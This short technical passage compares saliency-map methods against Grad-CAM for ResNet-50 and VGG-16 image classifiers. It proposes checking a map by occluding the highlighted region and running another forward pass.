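For ResNet-50 and similar networks, a user needs a specific reason to choose another method over Grad-CAM, such as small targets or closely related classes. Other methods can improve more on Grad-CAM for VGG-16, because its gradients are only a local approximation. If a decision depends on the map, the user can check the map by covering the highlighted region with plausible content and running one more forward pass. This check works with every method in the table.
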